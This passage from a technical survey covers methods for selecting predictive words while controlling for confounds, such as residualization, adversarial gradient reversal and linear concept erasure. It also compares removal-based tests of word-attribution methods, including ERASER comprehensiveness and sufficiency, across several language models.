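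The encoder has two versions. One processes the words in order with an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from word to word, and takes an attention-weighted average of the resulting states. The other uses only how often each word occurs, and it compressed each consumer complaint into a single number.

Pryzant and colleagues present deep residualization as a relative of RR that allows nonlinear interactions, but the two differ even when everything is linear. In the invented two-brand example, RR subtracts the full preliminary prediction from the outcome and gives "official" a weight of 0.064 instead of the true 0.10. Deep residualization can give the preliminary prediction any weight. With a linear output network and squared error, the best weight is about 0.89, and "official" then gets 0.10, as in RC.

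This match is exact only when there are two brands. With many brands, $\hat Y'$ is still one number per ad, so the output network may be unable to distinguish two brands with the same average click rate, even if one gets its clicks from its reputation and the other from its wording. RC avoids this by giving every brand its own variable.

### The adversarial selector

The adversarial selector uses the same encoders, but the confounds are not among its inputs. The encoding $e$ goes to several prediction heads, small networks that each predict one thing. One head predicts the outcome and the others predict the confounds. Training adjusts every head to make its predictions as accurate as possible, but it adjusts the encoder to reduce a different loss,

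$$\mathcal{L}_e = \mathcal{L}_Y - \mathcal{L}_C,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_Y$ is the error in predicting the outcome and $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the error in predicting the confounds. The encoder therefore changes in whatever way makes the outcome easier to predict and the confounds harder.

A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the confound heads makes this possible in a single training step. It leaves the encoding unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-1$ on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight. Each step therefore adjusts the brand head to be more accurate and the encoder to make that head less accurate. Some versions multiply by $-\lambda$ instead, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reversed gradient.

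This objective can penalize useful words. In the invented example, "official" appears in 80% of brand A's ads and 20% of brand B's, so knowing whether an ad contains the word is enough to guess the brand correctly 80% of the time. An encoding that records only whether the word is present therefore reveals the brand, even though "official" attracts clicks.

### Reading words off a trained network

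Both methods produce a trained network, from which the analyst must still extract a list of words. For the attention versions, Pryzant and colleagues average each word's attention weight over a test set and keep the words with the highest averages. For the word-frequency versions, they add up the absolute values of the weights that connect a word to the first hidden layer. A word with large weights there scores highly even if later layers make little use of those connections. Neither score shows whether a word raises or lowers the outcome.

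The study of advertisements needed that direction, so Pryzant and colleagues redesigned both networks to make the last step from the encoding to the outcome a single linear layer. Their *convolutional adversarial selector* slides a set of filters along the text. Each filter $i$ gives an activation $F_{i,j}$ for the phrase at position $j$, and the encoding contains the average activation of each filter. If $W^Y_{i,k}$ is the weight from filter $i$ to outcome class $k$, the phrase's score for that class is

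$$M_k(j) = \sum_i F_{i,j}\, W^Y_{i,k}.$$

For filters of one width, these scores average to exactly the text's contribution to the output for class $k$. The method comes from computer vision, where it shows which regions of an image support a label. To build a lexicon, the analyst averages each phrase's scores over the dataset.

The redesigned deep residualization, *directed residualization*, represents an ad by a list of ones and zeros showing which words it contains. One table of weights, $W^{\text{in}}$, turns this list into the encoding, and another, $W^{\text{out}}$, turns the encoding into a contribution to each class. The score of word $j$ for class $k$ follows every path from the word to the class, multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the results:

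$$M_k(j) = \sum_i W^{\text{in}}_{j,i}\, W^{\text{out}}_{i,k}.$$

The analyst can calculate this from the weights alone, without running the model on any text.

In this formula, multiplying the two tables gives one number per word and class, as in a logistic regression. Directed residualization therefore cannot represent one word changing the effect of another, unless the pair is in the vocabulary as a phrase. If it finds better words than RC, the improvement must come from how it handles the confounds or how training sets the weights, not from a richer representation of the text.

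### Complaints, courses and product listings

The first comparison covered eight established methods and four new ones, namely deep residualization and the adversarial selector with each of the two encoders. Pryzant and colleagues ran them on three datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Outcome | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a US consumer finance agency | 189,486 | Response within 15 days | Type of issue, financial product |
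| Stanford course descriptions | 141,753 | Logarithm of enrolment | Subject, level, timetable and other details |
| Health products on the Japanese site Rakuten | 59,487 | Logarithm of sales | Price, seller |

Each method chose 150 of the 10,000 most common words on each of 500 random splits of the data. On the complaints, the new methods had the highest informativeness coefficients, and deep residualization with word frequencies had the best ratio of informativeness to association with the confounds. The new methods again did best on the product listings. On the courses, the adversarial selector with attention did best, but RR and RC appeared to do better than deep residualization.

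Pryzant and colleagues do not explain the result on courses. The confounds there (subject, level and timetable) predict enrolment well, and one possible cause is that deep residualization condenses them into a single predicted enrolment, while RC keeps a separate weight for each category. The result still shows that a neural network that controls for confounds does not always beat a regression that does so.

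The word lists give some idea of what raises the scores. On the complaints, plain regression chose "fdcpa", the acronym of a debt-collection law, which reveals the financial product. It also chose "wells" and "fargo", which the coefficient does not discount because the bank was not among the confounds. Deep residualization chose "ma'am", "honor" and "submitted", which Pryzant and colleagues interpret as signs of respect and of a complainant who has already taken action.

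For courses, the adversarial selector chose words including "eating", "sexual", "future" and "project", several of which Pryzant and colleagues describe as appeals to universal student interests. But "eating" and "sexual" may also refer to a course's topic. Controlling for a course's subject does not control for topics within it, so the list may partly show which topics are popular rather than which descriptions are persuasive. For product listings, the selector chose polite Japanese prefixes and endings, while RR chose several numbers and "nichiban", the name of a medical adhesives company.

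### Search advertisements

The second comparison used the headlines of about 118,000 search ads (16,000 for apparel, 70,000 for jobs and 32,000 for real estate). The task was to separate ads with very high click-through rates from ads with very low ones. Pryzant and colleagues compared R, RC and RR with the earlier adversarial selector, its convolutional version and directed residualization. Each method chose 50 terms for high click-through rates and 50 for low ones, first from single words and then from phrases of up to four words.

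They ranked the lists by the *directed score* $I'$, which is the informativeness coefficient times the lexicon's average log-odds.

The table gives the results for high-performing apparel ads. Its last column is the share of all the apparel terms each method chose that contain a fashion retailer's name.

| Method | $I$, words | $I'$, words | $I$, phrases | $I'$, phrases | Retailer names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
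| Directed residualization | 0.119 | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.168 | 6.5% |
| Convolutional selector | 0.119 | 0.153 | 0.078 | 0.155 | 8.5% |
| Earlier adversarial selector | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.061 | 0.036 | 9% |
| R | 0.083 | 0.076 | 0.063 | 0.043 | 23% |
| RC | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.043 | 19% |
| RR | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 13% |

The new methods lead on the directed score, but part of that lead comes from the log-odds. For phrases, RC and the convolutional selector have the same informativeness coefficient, 0.078. The selector's directed score is more than three times as high because its phrases have average log-odds of 1.99, compared with 0.55 for RC's. The selector's phrases have a stronger raw association with high performance, but they don't predict clicks any better once the brand is known.

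The methods were ranked twelve times, for high and low performance, with single words and with phrases, in each of three kinds of ad. One of the two new methods led on the directed score in eleven rankings. On the informativeness coefficient alone, they led or tied for first in nine. In the other three, RC led for single words in high-performing job ads, with 0.071 against 0.061 for directed residualization; R led for phrases in low-performing real-estate ads, with 0.33 against 0.18, although it does not control for brand; and the earlier adversarial selector narrowly led for single words in low-performing real-estate ads.

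RC's 19% share of retailer names may come from the way regression divides a brand's effect. RC includes the brand as a variable, but when a name duplicates that variable, there is no unique way to divide the effect between the two. Many regression programs penalize large squared weights, which splits the effect evenly. In the invented example, the brand's effect of 0.50 would become 0.25 for the brand variable and 0.25 for the name, enough to put the name above "official" at 0.10.

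Pryzant and colleagues removed the controls to find out how much they contributed. The convolutional selector's informativeness coefficient fell by 0.24 on average without gradient reversal, and directed residualization's fell by 0.21 without the preliminary prediction from the confounds. These drops appear to be on the scale of the published tables, which multiply most coefficients by ten. The average log-odds hardly changed in either case. In one real-estate ad, both R and the selector without reversal gave weight to the name of a popular company, and gradient reversal moved weight away from it.

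These differences are harder to interpret because the ads were matched by landing page. If every ad belongs to exactly one pair, half of each landing site's ads are high-performing, so the site cannot predict performance. RR's first stage would then have almost nothing to subtract, and RR should choose nearly the same words as R. But R scored 0.083 on apparel words and RR scored 0.036. Either the pairing left the brands unbalanced, or R and RR differed in something besides their control for the brand.

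### Deep residualization on peer reviews

Fytas, Rizos and Specia (2021), in *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?*, tried deep residualization with text as the confound. They wanted to know which words in a peer review are associated with a recommendation to accept, after controlling for the paper's subject. Their data, 1,300 reviews from the machine learning conference ICLR 2017, had no subject labels, so they fed each paper's abstract to SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, and gave the resulting embedding to the confound network.

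For 50-word lexicons from an attention network, deep residualization raised the informativeness coefficient from 0.025 to 0.091. The F1 score for predicting the recommendation fell from 0.60 to 0.59 using the words alone, but rose from 0.60 to 0.64 using the words with the abstract. A control for confounds should have this effect, since it replaces words that repeat the subject with words that add information beyond it. For example, "variational" and "lda", which name machine learning techniques, dropped out of the top 50.

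The gain was smaller when Fytas and colleagues encoded the reviews with SciBERT and selected words with LIME. The coefficient rose from 0.012 to 0.030, and many technical terms remained. They compared networks with and without deep residualization but did not test RC or RR, so their results confirm that the control helps a network, but a regression might have done as well.

### Whether adversarial training removes the confound

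During adversarial training, the accuracy of the confound head is an unreliable check on whether the encoding still contains information about the confound. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that the encoding can retain this information even when the head's accuracy falls to chance.

They trained LSTM encoders on tweets to predict either the sentiment of emojis removed from the tweet or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They used gradient reversal to try to remove the author's race, gender or age group from the encodings. A model inferred the race labels from dialect and location. Every attribute was evenly balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the *attacker*, to recover the attribute from the encodings. When the task was sentiment and the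 attribute was race, the confound head had 49.0% accuracy when training stopped, but an attacker with the same architecture reached 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| User mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
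| User mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| User mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth of the information about gender. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger confound heads, stronger reversal and several heads at once. Five heads reduced the attacker's accuracy for race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but the main task no longer trained with ten heads. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed all the information.

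They also found that tweets contained rarer words when the attackers consistently recovered the author's race than when the attackers were split. They attribute this to rare words receiving few updates in training, so that their embeddings can still identify a group. The same could happen with the names of small brands in a lexicon study.

Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, observed that an encoder trained to remove a confound can retain it in a different form. Their classifiers predicted a writer's native language from English text, and the confound was the topic, since people who mention Sweden are often Swedish. The topics were unlabelled, so they estimated them from the words most strongly associated with each language. They then alternated between training a confound head to recover the topics and training the encoder until that head could not. Each time, the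 head's predictions became uninformative, but after retraining it could recover the topics again. Kumar and colleagues therefore kept every earlier head and trained the encoder against heads drawn at random from the collection.

On essays by learners with eleven native languages, Kumar and colleagues' procedure raised accuracy on unfamiliar essay prompts from 58.3% for an ordinary classifier to 60.4%, with almost no loss on familiar prompts. Gradient reversal failed, reaching 12.7% on familiar prompts, compared with 61.9% for their procedure. They note that gradient reversal has worked for categories such as gender, and attribute its failure here to the topics being proportions. On Reddit posts, their procedure was less accurate than the ordinary classifier on unfamiliar forums (22.9% against 25.7%), but it beat the other methods of demoting topics.

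Kumar and colleagues' lexicons also show that some ways of scoring words can hide a remaining confound. For the Reddit posts, the words with the highest average attention were "the", "in", "to" and other function words, which on its own would suggest that the classifier had stopped using topics. But when they scored the same model's words by gradients, the list still contained "greece", "romania", "france" and "finland".

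Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, tested gradient reversal on a planted confound. They trained BERT to tell short sentences from long ones and added a misleading word to the start of each sentence. The word agreed with the correct label 90% of the time in training and 50% in the test. Accuracy was 76.0% with ordinary training, 78.4% with gradient reversal, and 85.0% with training without the misleading word, so gradient reversal recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Their own method penalizes the model when training examples that share the misleading word influence a prediction more than those that do not. It reached 80.5%, and a simpler variant reached 82.2%.

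Leakage makes a lexicon less trustworthy, but it cannot inflate the lexicon's informativeness coefficient, because the evaluation supplies the true confounds separately. The risk is greater for an analyst who skips that evaluation and treats a confound head's chance-level accuracy as proof that the words carry no information about the brand.

### Removing the confound by a formula

Linear concept erasure avoids the contest between encoder and confound head by calculating what to remove. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a category from a set of features better than a constant guess if and only if every category has the same average features. An equivalent condition is that every feature has zero covariance with the category. The method makes the smallest change to the features that satisfies this condition:

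$$r(x) = x - A^{+} Q A\,\big(x - E[X]\big).$$

Here $A$ rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $Q$ picks out the directions that vary with the confound, and $A^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

Erasure can be applied to a lexicon in the invented ads, with each ad represented by whether it contains "official", "simple" and brand A's name. Erasing the brand subtracts the brand's average from "official" and adds back the overall average of 0.5. The value becomes 0.7 or −0.3 in brand A's ads and 1.3 or 0.3 in brand B's, so the average is 0.5 for both brands. A regression of clicks on the erased features recovers the true effects, 0.10 for "official" and 0.09 for "simple". Erasure here residualizes the words, which is equivalent to RC by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem.

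If the ads never mention the brand's name, however, "official" is the only sign of the brand in the text, and the formula removes it entirely. RC would still give the word 0.10, because RC receives the brand as a separate variable. An analyst who knows the confounds therefore does better to subtract each brand's averages than to erase the brand using the text alone. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes this kind of loss as a known problem of linear methods and looks for ways to reduce it without giving up the guarantee.

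The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the example, the four possible values for "official" are all different, so a nonlinear classifier could identify the brand every time. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls removing such information largely an open problem. The remaining information is a problem if the analyst passes the erased features to a deep network, but not if the analyst reads the lexicon from a linear model, which cannot use it.

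Linear erasure has worked well in other applications. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used it to remove information about language from embeddings of Swiss court summaries, so that a search would find the same case in another language. Retrieval improved in every setting except one where it was already perfect.

### Discovery with sparse autoencoders

Recent work on identifying what in a text predicts an outcome often replaces words with features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to reconstruct a text's embedding from a small number of active features. Each feature tends to correspond to one recognizable concept. A regression selects the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then reads texts in which each selected feature is active and describes the feature, for example as "asks students to explain concepts to one another".

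Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, added control for confounds to this procedure. Their baseline is the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most weights to zero, without any control. One of their methods first subtracts group averages from both the features and the outcome,

$$\tilde z_{i} = z_{i} - \bar z_{g(i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y_{g(i)},$$

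where $g(i)$ is the group that text $i$ belongs to, such as its topic. RR residualizes only the outcome, so this avoids the bias that makes RR's weights too small. The full version also gives texts from rare groups more weight. Another method, the interaction lasso, allows a feature to have a different effect in each group.

Xu and colleagues tested these methods on pairs of collections that they built from summaries of US congressional bills, with known differences between the two. In one test, the relevant differences were in topics that were rare in one collection. They scored each method by how well its statements matched the known differences, using an F1 score averaged over ten runs.

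| Method | Relevant topics rare (35% setting) | Differences reverse between periods |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso without control | 0.235 | 0.362 |
| Subtracting group averages | 0.429 | 0.398 |
| Subtracting averages and reweighting | 0.605 | 0.335 |
| Interaction lasso | 0.226 | 0.576 |
| Language model shown texts and group labels | 0.178 | 0.325 |
| Descriptions from random texts | 0.299 | 0.381 |
| Descriptions from correctly chosen texts | 0.682 | 0.788 |

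Controlling for the groups made a large difference, but only when the method's assumptions fit the data. Subtracting averages assumes that a feature's effect has the same direction in every group. When Xu and colleagues reversed the differences between bills from before and after 2011, subtracting averages did no better than the uncontrolled lasso, and only the interaction lasso did significantly better. Simply showing a language model the group labels did not work in either test.

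On real data, Xu and colleagues asked experts to rate the statements that only one method had found. The outcome was party in a dataset of congressional speeches, and the quality of the teacher's response to students' errors in a dataset of mathematics lessons. Statements from the controlled method averaged 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.50 for the uncontrolled lasso. These averages cover only five statements per method, each rated by two experts. The baselines did not include the 2018 neural methods or a lasso with the groups as extra variables, which would be the equivalent of RC.

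Subtracting known group averages also does not remove confounds that the researcher has not recorded. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses sparse features to represent confounds that appear only in the text. Zhang and Cai treat text in the same way.

The methods that produce fixed-length lists all return the set number of words, such as 150, even if fewer affect the outcome. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, instead tests each of about 10,000 sparse features separately and limits the probability of making $k$ or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses $k$. This method returns an empty list if no feature passes.

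In Carlson's main example, participants in an experiment receive randomly assigned information and then write about their reactions, and the tests identify which concepts became more or less common as a result. Randomizing the information removes the need to control for confounds when estimating its effect on the text, which is the outcome of the experiment. The wording itself is not randomized, so an advertiser who wants to know which words attract clicks would have to run an experiment that randomizes the words.

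## Scoring attributions by removing words

A lexicon can predict clicks well without showing what a particular classifier relies on. Researchers test that by removing words, as in *ERASER*. If the output hardly changes when the highest-scored words are removed, the classifier probably did not need them.

Removal tests need no human annotations, so researchers can run them on any text that a classifier accepts. They also don't depend on people's ideas about what the evidence should be. Nobody marking the evidence for atheism in a newsgroup post would choose "Posting", the header word that Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier relied on. A comparison with human rationales would therefore penalize an attribution that found this word, while a removal test would credit it because the classifier's confidence should fall when the word is removed. Most removal tests need only a ranking of words by importance,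 so they can compare attention weights with Shapley values even though the two have different scales.

### The scores on a five-word review

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the $k$ words with the highest attribution scores. DeYoung and colleagues pair comprehensiveness with a second score, sufficiency:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

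Here $x \setminus r$ is the text without the top words, and $f(r)$ is the label's probability when the classifier is given only those words. Unlike comprehensiveness, sufficiency is better when lower, since the right words should be enough to predict the label.

Suppose a classifier labels "a superb and moving film" as positive. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
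|---|---|
| a superb and moving film | 0.96 |
| a and moving film | 0.91 |
| a and film | 0.55 |
| a and moving | 0.90 |
| a and | 0.52 |
| superb moving | 0.97 |
| superb film | 0.95 |

Method A ranks the words "superb", "moving", "film". Method B ranks them "superb", "film", "moving". With $k = 2$, method A has a comprehensiveness of $0.96 - 0.55 = 0.41$ and a sufficiency of $0.96 - 0.97 = -0.01$. Method B has a comprehensiveness of $0.96 - 0.90 = 0.06$ and a sufficiency of $0.96 - 0.95 = 0.01$. The methods differ by 0.35 in comprehensiveness but only 0.02 in sufficiency because the review contains two words of praise, and either is enough for the classifier. Removing the top two words therefore lowers the probability substantially only if both are words of praise, while keeping only those two preserves it if at least one is.

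Both scores depend on the choice of $k$. The average that *ERASER* takes over several percentages, which avoids a single choice, is the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)\big],$$

where $r_k$ contains the words removed by step $k$, and step 0 removes nothing. Removing one, two and three words gives method A $(0 + 0.05 + 0.41 + 0.44)/4 = 0.225$ and method B $(0 + 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.44)/4 = 0.1375$. After three steps both methods have removed the same words, but A caused the large drop earlier. Averaging $f(x) - f(r_k)$ gives the corresponding version of sufficiency.

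### ERASER and its two rankings

DeYoung and colleagues built both scores on earlier work, adapting the curve from research on image classifiers. Their contribution was to package the scores with data in one format, starter code and a public table of results. They described how to measure faithfulness as an open question. One version of their test used human labels indirectly, because it set $k$ to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset.

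LIME ranked first on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of the seven datasets. The gradient beat attention weights on comprehensiveness on all seven, but attention weights beat the gradient on sufficiency on five. On those five datasets, a researcher choosing between the two methods would pick a different one depending on which score they used.

Researchers still use these scores on much larger models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of the effects of removing some attention layers from language models, applies both scores to 200 texts per dataset and cites the *ERASER* results as a reason for choosing LIME and KernelSHAP over attention. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses equivalent scores, called disruption and recovery, to test a new method on models with up to 32 billion parameters. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports both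 scores for six language models, but uses only seven prompts.

### A comparison across three kinds of network

*ERASER* used one network design for each dataset, so it could not show whether the ranking depended on the design. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues trained three designs (a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT) on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it (the e-SNLI dataset), classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and classifying the sentiment of tweets. They trained each model five times with different random seeds.

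They compared LIME, leaving a word out, Shapley values approximated by sampling, and three gradient-based methods, including guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass. For each gradient-based method, they combined the values for a word's embedding in two ways, by averaging them and by taking their L2 norm.

Their removal test replaces 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words with a mask token, highest-scored first. It measures the area under the curve of the classifier's F1 score, so a lower area is better. These are the results for BERT, on a scale from 0 to 100:

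| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient, length | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Leaving a word out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Gradient times input, average | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Random order | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

A gradient method that used the vector's length had the lowest area in all nine combinations of model and dataset. But on film reviews with BERT, no method clearly beat a random order. The Shapley result on e-SNLI is identical to the random one, including the standard deviation, which may be a copying error.

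The choice between length and average mattered as much as the choice of method. On e-SNLI, gradient times input ranked first with the length and last with the average. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging several hundred values smooths out the differences between words. Positive and negative values also cancel in an average, while the length ignores their sign. The average did no better than chance here, even though it ranks words in the same order as the sum of the contributions of a word's embedding, which is the version closest to the formula $w_i x_i$ for a linear model.

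The poor result for leaving a word out is surprising, because that method measures almost the same thing as the first step of a removal test. One possible reason is that other words in a text carry the same information. In the five-word review, removing "superb" alone lowers the classifier's output by only 0.05, so a method that removes one word at a time would miss most of that word's importance. Another possible reason is that the method replaced words with a zero token, while the test used a mask token.

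Removal was one of five properties that Atanasova and colleagues tested, and different methods led on the others:

- **Agreement with human rationales.** Gradient times input, combined by length, did best for BERT.
- **Confidence.** Shapley sampling, LIME and leaving a word out were the best predictors of how confident the model was. All three compute their scores from changes in the model's output, so this is unsurprising.
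- **Consistency between models.** When two trained copies of a network process a text similarly inside, their attributions should also be similar. No method led throughout, but leaving a word out did best for the LSTM.
- **Consistency between texts.** The same comparison for pairs of texts in one model gave low to moderate correlations, mainly for LIME and the gradient methods.

When scores were averaged over all five properties, a gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations, and LIME came first in two. Gradient methods also took far less computation. For BERT on e-SNLI, Shapley sampling took about 330 times as much.

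### Five language models on the same film reviews

The ranking of methods can change even between closely related networks. For *M4*, a 2023 benchmark for images and text, Li, Du and colleagues fine-tuned five language models to classify film reviews: DistilBERT, two sizes of BERT, ERNIE 2.0 and RoBERTa. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and methods designed for transformers, including two versions of Bidirectional Explanations.

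One of their scores is the AOPC with the most relevant words removed first. Another, the *area between the perturbation curves*, also removes the least relevant words first and measures the gap:

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x \setminus \text{bottom } k) - f(x \setminus \text{top } k)\big].$$

An attribution needs to rank words well at both the top and the bottom of its order to score well on this measure. Although the two scores are based on the same curve, their correlation was only 0.29 across all the models and methods in the benchmark, including those for images.

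Li and colleagues ranked the six methods by a score that adds standardized results on removal to a measure of how closely the attributions match those for other models. Bidirectional Explanations came first for DistilBERT, integrated gradients for the smaller BERT and RoBERTa, and LIME for the larger BERT and ERNIE. But LIME came fifth for RoBERTa, and integrated gradients came fifth for DistilBERT. Only SmoothGrad kept the same rank, coming last for all five models. Li and colleagues suspect that the amount of noise it adds is hard to set for word embeddings.

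Bidirectional Explanations did best on all four vision transformers, so Li and colleagues' general conclusion in its favour is based mostly on images. They also caution that LIME's calculation partly overlaps with the test, which gives LIME an advantage over methods that never run the classifier on texts with words missing.

### Toolkits and partial removal

Several software packages now let researchers run such comparisons on their own classifiers. According to Dhaini and colleagues, Captum provides 22 attribution methods but only two evaluation scores, while ferret, designed for text, has five methods and six scores. Their own package, *EvalxNLP*, replaces the original comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores with "soft" versions. Deleting words produces texts unlike those the classifier learned from, so the soft versions instead zero parts of each word's embedding at random, with probabilities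 set by the word's attribution score.

The plain gradient ranked first in the trial on both soft scores but last on a third removal score, which measures how much performance falls when the top-ranked words are removed entirely. SHAP-I, a version of SHAP that includes interactions between words, ranked second on soft comprehensiveness and last on soft sufficiency.

Those two methods also spread importance most evenly over the text, which may explain their lead on soft comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that soft scores depend on the size of the attribution scores as well as their order. A method that gives every word 0.9 does well on both soft tests without identifying which words matter, because the sufficiency test keeps about nine words in ten and the comprehensiveness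 test removes about nine in ten.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words, $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ between 0 and 1. Their method, Grad-ELLM, did well on the corrected comprehensiveness score for both classification and open-ended generation on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. No method dominated on the corrected sufficiency score.

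### A new method in first place

Papers that propose an attribution method usually include a removal test in which the new method scores best. *Contrast-CAT* is a recent example with an unusually broad comparison. For each word and layer, the method subtracts the network's activations for a reference text from its activations for the input. The reference is a text for which the classifier gives the label in question almost no probability. The method then weights the difference by the gradient and the attention, and sums the results over all layers.

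The main comparison covers eleven attribution methods on BERT, using reviews from Amazon, Yelp, IMDB and SST-2 (short extracts from film reviews). The table gives the average drop in probability when between 10% and 90% of the words are removed, highest-scored first. The last column gives the drop for one of the methods, attention multiplied by its gradient, when the lowest-scored words are removed first.

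| Dataset | New method | Best competitor | Attention times gradient, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.703 | 0.560 | 0.707 |
| Yelp | 0.687 | 0.494 | 0.660 |
| SST-2 | 0.654 | 0.463 | 0.681 |
| IMDB | 0.738 | 0.644 | 0.709 |
| Average | 0.696 | 0.540 | 0.689 |

The new method's score is on average 1.30 times that of the best competitor. In further tests with news articles and four more models, the average margins were 1.31 for DistilBERT, 1.61 for RoBERTa, 2.78 for GPT-2 and 1.74 for Llama-2 with seven billion parameters.

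Most of the lead on BERT comes from a filtering step. *Contrast-CAT* computes attributions with 30 reference texts per class, runs a deletion test on each attribution, and keeps only those that do well. Without this step, the average falls from 0.696 to 0.556, slightly above the 0.540 of the best competitors. The filter is a legitimate part of the method, but its test closely resembles the one used to rank the methods, and none of the competitors could select their attributions this way.

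The reversed column raises another doubt, because attention times gradient ranked words in an informative but backwards order. With the highest-scored words removed first, its average drop was 0.071, one of the worst results. Flipping the sign of its scores would reverse the order and bring it level with the new method on these four datasets, though not on the news articles (0.379 against 0.434). Two competitors also ranked words backwards on GPT-2 with IMDB reviews, which inflates the new method's margin there. The competitors did not include LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients or leaving a word out.

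### Language models used as classifiers

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared attention with the gradient on seven language models of up to eight billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The models classified SST-2 extracts, IMDB reviews, e-SNLI sentence pairs and news topics. The researchers used a form of sufficiency test, keeping the top 20% of the words and counting how often these preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size.

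On the short SST-2 texts, attention beat the gradient for all seven models when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two were close for the more capable models. On e-SNLI, which method did better depended on the model and the removal operator. For Llama-3.2 under deletion, attention won 86.4% of its comparisons with random words and the gradient won 83.7%. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other words with words from other texts, attention won 42.6% and the gradient won 83.4%.

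### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

These studies agree most on specific weaknesses, such as attention weights often doing worse on comprehensiveness than on sufficiency. Attention did worse than both the gradient and LIME on comprehensiveness in every *ERASER* dataset. It did better against the gradient when the test kept the top words, both in *ERASER* and in Basu and Chakraborty's short reviews. This would make sense if attention tends to pick out a few strong cues but misses others that could take their place.

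The studies differ on which method scores best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) focuses on cases where two scores rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This happens with LIME and the gradient on a single collection of film reviews. The first two rows below come from DeYoung and colleagues, the third from Atanasova and colleagues, and the rest from Dhaini and colleagues.

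| Classifier | Score | LIME | Gradient | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with LSTM | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.187 | 0.142 | LIME |
| BERT with LSTM | Sufficiency (lower) | 0.093 | 0.112 | LIME |
| BERT | Area under masking curve (lower) | 0.590 | 0.491 | Gradient |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Area under masking curve (lower) | 0.488 | 0.501 | LIME |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Soft comprehensiveness (higher) | 0.089 | 0.251 | Gradient |
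| XLM-RoBERTa | Soft sufficiency (lower) | 0.0022 | 0.0015 | Gradient |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Loss when top words are dropped (lower) | 0.920 | 0.956 | LIME |

Some of these reversals may come from differences between the scores. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.60 that leaves the label unchanged counts in *ERASER* but does not affect an F1 score. Different scores cannot explain the two rows for the masking curve, which use the same score on the same collection and still give opposite orders. The classifiers in those rows differ, and so may details such as how many text variants LIME samples. Chance could also play a part, since over the five training runs of BERT the standard deviation was 0.137 for LIME and 0.092 for the gradient, about as large as the gap of 0.099 between them.

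## Whether removal tests measure the attribution or the damaged text

In the invented five-word review, deleting "superb" and "moving" leaves "a and film", and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.96 to 0.55. A removal test treats the entire fall as the effect of losing those two words, but part of it may come from the broken sentence. Reviewers don't write "a and film", so the training data contained nothing like it. Text unlike the training data is called an *out-of-distribution input*, and a classifier's output on it may be arbitrary.

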